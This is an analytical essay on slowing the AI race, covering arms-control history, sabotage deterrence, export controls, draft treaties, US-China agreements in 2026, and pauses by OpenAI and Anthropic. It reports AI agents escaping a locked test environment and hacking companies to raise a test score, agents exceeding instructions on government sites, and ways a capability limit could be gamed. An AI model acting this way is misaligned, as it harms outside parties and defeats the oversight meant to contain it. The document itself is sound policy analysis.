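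At the Washington Naval Conference, Japan wanted a fleet 70% as large as America's. American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams and knew it would settle for 60%. Japan accepted partly because Britain and the United States promised not to fortify new bases in much of the western Pacific, which meant a smaller Japanese fleet could still defend its home waters. The promise made it safer for Japan to stay behind in the naval race, which the ratio alone would not have done.

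The powers largely kept to the battleship limits, since a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. But the treaty capped the size of each cruiser at 10,000 tons without capping the number, and the signatories were soon building cruisers of that size. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the limit. The United States and Japan also turned unfinished battlecruisers and a battleship into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed, and carriers later mattered more than battleships in the Pacific war. A second treaty in 1930 limited cruisers too. But many Japanese officers resented their country's lower ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

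Negotiators in 1972 limited launchers because satellites could count missile silos and submarines. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see. The United States was already fitting its missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. The number of American strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

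The limit on anti-missile defences lasted longer. As long as neither country could stop the other's missiles, each had less reason to build more of its own. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Verification worked, in that American intelligence found the radar in 1983, but Moscow didn't admit the violation until 1989. Taking six years to settle a dispute would be far too slow for AI.

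A cap on training runs would have the same weakness as the cap on launchers, because developers could put more effort into better algorithms or into further training of existing models. Scher therefore argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power. Such an agreement would be harder to get around, but also much harder to verify.

### Threats of sabotage

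A state that can't get an agreement might threaten to wreck its rival's project. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw the project as a bid for dominance. It might start by covertly interfering with training runs, go on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government knows that its project is vulnerable, none expects to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe that it already describes the position of the great powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear what would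 provoke an attack and build data centres far from cities.

If the threat works, it weakens premise 3, because a follower that can stop the leader from finishing doesn't need to keep up. But an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence cannot hold when the first state to get AGI wins everything. Each government then has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival does. The article calls this the "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is dangerous but are more afraid of losing.

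The article assumes that a state can finish before anyone stops it, which a threat of sabotage is meant to prevent. It also treats the danger as the same whether one state races or two, so its conclusion depends on premise 4. Its objection still applies when governments only half believe the threat. A state that thinks an attack would come too late, or would delay its project by only a few months, has good reason to hide the work and hurry.

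Timing is a more serious problem. A country can wait until an enemy has launched its nuclear missiles and still retaliate, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds. Nobody knows how close to superintelligence is too close, and outsiders can't see the models that companies use only internally. The saboteur may start a war over a project that would have failed anyway, but if it waits too long, the developer may have copied its model to other sites. China would also have to convince the United States that it would bomb an American data centre despite the risk of nuclear war. A threat of covert sabotage is more believable, but such sabotage is less likely to stop a determined government for long.

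### Denial through export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls slow China down whether or not it agrees, and a longer American lead would give American companies more time for safety work. Amodei made this argument at Davos. Washington tightened the controls again in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Commerce Department's new restrictions also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent chips.

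Controls also give China a reason to do without American chips. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators agree that further curbs will only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. People who want the controls lifted would probably argue this whether or not it was true, but Bessent has described behaviour that fits it. He said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own chips. He also thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If he is right, the controls may work well for several years before their full side effects appear.

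Denial would also have side effects on the other instruments. Inspectors can track new chips because a handful of companies make them, so a separate Chinese chip industry would require inspections at Chinese factories. Denial is the opposite of the deal in Stafford and Trager's model, where lifting export controls is one way to share technology. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a longer lead can make a leader less willing to slow down.

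### Three plans for slowing down

People who want a slower pace combine these instruments in different ways. The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop research toward superintelligence and limit the size of training runs. People could keep using today's safe AI applications.

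The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably took in 2023. Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips would have to accept monitoring. Satellites reliably find only clusters about 600 times that size, so the coalition would have to find most small clusters through sales records, declarations and informers. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

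The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the United States should pause AI research and development on its own as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, based either on Scher and colleagues' draft, which Lifland calls Plan S, or on the group's own Plan A. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would switch to Plan B, which means resuming development as slowly as it could without losing and trying to slow China down as well.

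A pause would use up some of the United States' lead, so it would give China better evidence of American intentions than peaceful statements, which even the most aggressive governments make in Baliga and Sjöström's model. American officials would have to decide whether China was refusing on principle or bargaining for better terms, and if they misjudged, they could restart a race that China was willing to end.

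The third plan is to slow down only at home and rely on the existing lead over China. Lifland infers this view from Amodei's second essay, which rarely mentions international coordination, though Amodei never says outright that a domestic slowdown would be enough. Amodei wants the law to require his proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's median forecast is that such a rule, if it took effect in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The group stresses that both figures are very uncertain.

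By Epoch AI's measure, China's open models are about four months behind, so a domestic slowdown of that length would use up roughly all of the United States' lead. That might be acceptable if a few months were enough to make the next models safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, and no estimate of the American lead is close to that long. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, which nobody can yet measure. But all the plans start with American companies slowing down.

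### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China began with much smaller steps. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's State Council confirming both in almost the same words. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

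Bessent gave more detail on the plans on 10 November, in a speech reported by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

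Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how this would work. Bessent added that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead.

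None of these steps obliges either country to develop AI more slowly, or lets it check how fast the other is going. A government could learn of a rival's accident through the incident channel if the rival chose to report it, but the channel would not reveal a secret training run. Comparing test methods could be more useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can slow down together only if both see enough danger, and shared tests might bring the two governments' estimates closer together. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

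## Attempts by AI companies to slow down in 2026

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI twice paused the training of its newest models, and Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks. Companies in a race can therefore hold back, at least briefly. But one group of forecasters estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days. Both companies want longer slowdowns that would also bind their rivals, but nobody had agreed to one by early December.

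### The summer incidents and the employees' letter

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios, the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training. Sam Altman, its chief executive and a leading advocate of fast development, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for more capable models.

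The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared the same month. Its signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped word the letter, so it was not simply a staff protest against management.

Although the letter describes race lock-in, OpenAI had just stopped training without waiting for anyone else. A company may have its own reasons to stop after a frightening accident, such as fixing the fault and reassuring customers and regulators. Such a pause ends when the company thinks it has fixed the problem, and rivals can't predict or plan around it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable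 pacing across the frontier".

### September: an essay, a second pause and an accord

In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful public model at the time. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the idea of "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes. He thought no company had made enough progress on monitoring its models, or on alignment (getting AI to behave as people intend), to continue at full speed for much longer. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned that week. Axios quotes Coxon as saying neither company was acting responsibly.

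Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Besides the speed of recent progress, he was worried by the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, if more capable, could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
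2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar limits with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Evaluators can tell others whether a company is keeping its promises, but they don't slow it down. The second step needs the government's help, because some forms of coordination between companies are, in Amodei's words, "legally challenging". Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

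Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman responded by supporting safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. A week later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared global standards. It also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with using it to work on alignment and keeping people involved in the process. Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow down was AI that improves AI, which OpenAI hoped would also help solve the safety problem.

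OpenAI announced another pause in training in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had more safeguards in place, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. President Trump was unmoved and said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

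On 29 September, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators, and Amodei says the accord called for similar steps across the industry.

### The announcements of 30 November

Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. He said no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

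Anthropic will also run an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and related projects.

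On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argued that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

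The table separates what the two companies had done by early December from what they wanted the whole industry to do.

| Company | Done without waiting for rivals | Proposed for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delayed a pretraining run by at least six weeks; adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment; moved staff to safety work; gave outside evaluators access | A law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and waits of 60 to 90 days, with power to block unsafe models |
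| OpenAI | Paused training in July and September; published figures on its pretraining progress | Shared limits on capability, which companies could pass only with enough safeguards |

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell how much of its delay is a real sacrifice. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, it would be giving nothing up. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. The evaluators could help settle the question if Anthropic let them publish its original schedule.

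### What six weeks is worth

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of both of Anthropic's measures with its forecasting model. Lifland gives these medians and thinks the first is slightly too low.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI takes over AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
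| The same wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep improving their training methods, running smaller experiments and getting more out of existing models, and the delayed run can use everything they learn in the meantime. The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research.

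The size of that loss depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. If it would have made research 6% faster, getting it 42 days late would lose the company about two and a half days of progress. If it would have doubled the speed of research, the same delay would lose 42 days of progress. These are not the AI Futures Project's own numbers, but by the same reasoning, a short delay could matter much more once AI does most of the research.

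The 14-day wait applies directly to the use of AI to build new AI, and it restarts with each new frontier model, so a company that follows it always builds its next system with slightly older AI. The two-week rule can therefore postpone later milestones by more than a single six-week delay. The estimates assume that the rule lasts throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, but Anthropic has called it an experiment.

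Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a delay that set back all its work by six weeks would use up half its lead. But if its research loses only two or three days, as the AI Futures Project estimates, its next model might reach customers six weeks late and still be nearly as far ahead of rival models as it would have been without the delay. The delay could therefore cost Anthropic some sales without doing much to slow the arrival of dangerous AI.

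There is some evidence that six weeks now matters more than it used to. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined figures that OpenAI published in November on how well 13 of its models predict text, and found that this measure had improved about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. At the new rate, six weeks brings about as much improvement as ten months did before. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company that stopped all research for six weeks would now give up a great deal of progress, but Anthropic has not stopped all research.

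The six-week delay also looks short compared with the time Amodei has suggested safety requires. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment. If rivals continue at full speed, a delay at Anthropic postpones the first dangerous model only if Anthropic would have built it.

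### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct next word or part of a word a one-in-ten chance on average (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 10. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss.

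Pachocki had proposed the measure in the week before the announcement. Under his plan, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity, and to limits on other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. A common limit would suit companies in a coordination game because each would know what the others had promised, though they would still need a way to check that the others were keeping their promises.

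Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called their principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes what OpenAI had committed to by then, but the plan does identify a quantity that the companies already track, which gives them something definite to negotiate about.

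Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, and noted that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two problems Anthropic saw with a limit on pretraining. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

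Lorica notes that two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated the two models the same.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

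Companies could also game a limit on pretraining perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would do badly at predicting ordinary text, so it could stay within the limit despite its abilities. They still think a perplexity limit would be good as part of a larger set of rules, but less useful than other proposals. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, which would also slow the work that continues during a pretraining delay.

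### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs before the company will train or release it. Some frameworks let the company lower these requirements if rivals go ahead without similar protections.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stricter than the other developer's.

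Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar exception, which applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small, which is premise 4 of the race argument. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. According to press reports at the time, the new version dropped an earlier promise to hold back models whose safeguards weren't ready, and promised a delay only if Anthropic considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

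Clauses like these spread acceleration from one company to the next. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a second may relax its own rules in response, and a third can then cite both as grounds for relaxing its rules too. Each company follows its published policy, and only the first has chosen to race. This resembles the chain of thresholds in Granovetter's model, except that the companies have announced some of their thresholds in advance.

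The wording of these clauses affects how easily one company's weaker safeguards lead others to weaken theirs. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival releases a model, which everyone can see. Anthropic's old exception also covered a rival that was about to pass the dangerous level, so a mistaken forecast could have triggered it, much as mistaken intelligence estimates triggered acceleration in the missile race. OpenAI also promises to stay stricter than the rival, which prevents two companies with the same clause from endlessly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But a third company with very weak safeguards could still lead both to lower theirs.

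Including an exception is understandable, because if a company would abandon an absolute promise under pressure, a conditional one is more honest. It also lets rivals see what they would have to do to keep the promise in force. Conditions can also spread restraint from one company to another. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down if others verifiably did so.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also made some promises with no exception for rivals. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Neither company has said what evidence would make it stop.

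A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's post shows why Anthropic would find it hard to keep its promise. Suppose the company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it develops powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if someone else does. It would then consider the danger very high but still see quitting as a mistake. Every company that trusts itself more than its rivals can reason this way, even though they can't all be the most trustworthy.

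### How rivals and critics responded

OpenAI and Anthropic did respond to each other's openness. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Less than two weeks later, Kaplan said that Anthropic was "responding in kind". This matching was helpful, though each company gave up only some secrecy. In its 30 November statement, OpenAI proposed shared limits and pointed to its September pause, but did not offer a new delay to match Anthropic's.

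Amodei hopes good practices will spread through what he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, which also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore pushes others to race toward superintelligence as well as better safety. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

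Some critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said that technology companies have long supported policies in public while paying lobbyists to oppose them. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits. Altman's public support for independent auditors is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a law that required them.

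Others argue that slowing down protects the companies that are already ahead. In August, David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". Both can be right, depending on the rule. Large companies can more easily afford audits and risk assessments, so these requirements favour incumbents unless the law exempts smaller companies. A cap on capability, however, stops the leaders first and gives the companies below it time to catch up.

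The companies that said they wanted a slower pace did not obviously suffer for it. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and might have expected its new investors to dislike a delay. ABC News reports that its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced a six-week delay. Other news may have moved the price, and investors may have judged that six weeks would not hurt the business. Still, other companies did not see an immediate financial penalty that might have deterred them from slowing down.

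The objection with the most support in Washington is that slowing down helps China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A single six-week delay would preserve most of that lead, even if it set back all of a company's work. Repeated delays by every American company could eliminate it, particularly if the lead is closer to the four months that Epoch AI measured for open models. Amodei responds, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That argument supports a short delay better than the extra year or two Amodei would like.

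It is too early to tell how long Anthropic's restraint will last. The company announced the delay while its position was secure, and Amodei has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If a rival releases a stronger model before then and Anthropic still waits, that will be much better evidence that a company can decline to race than the announcement was.
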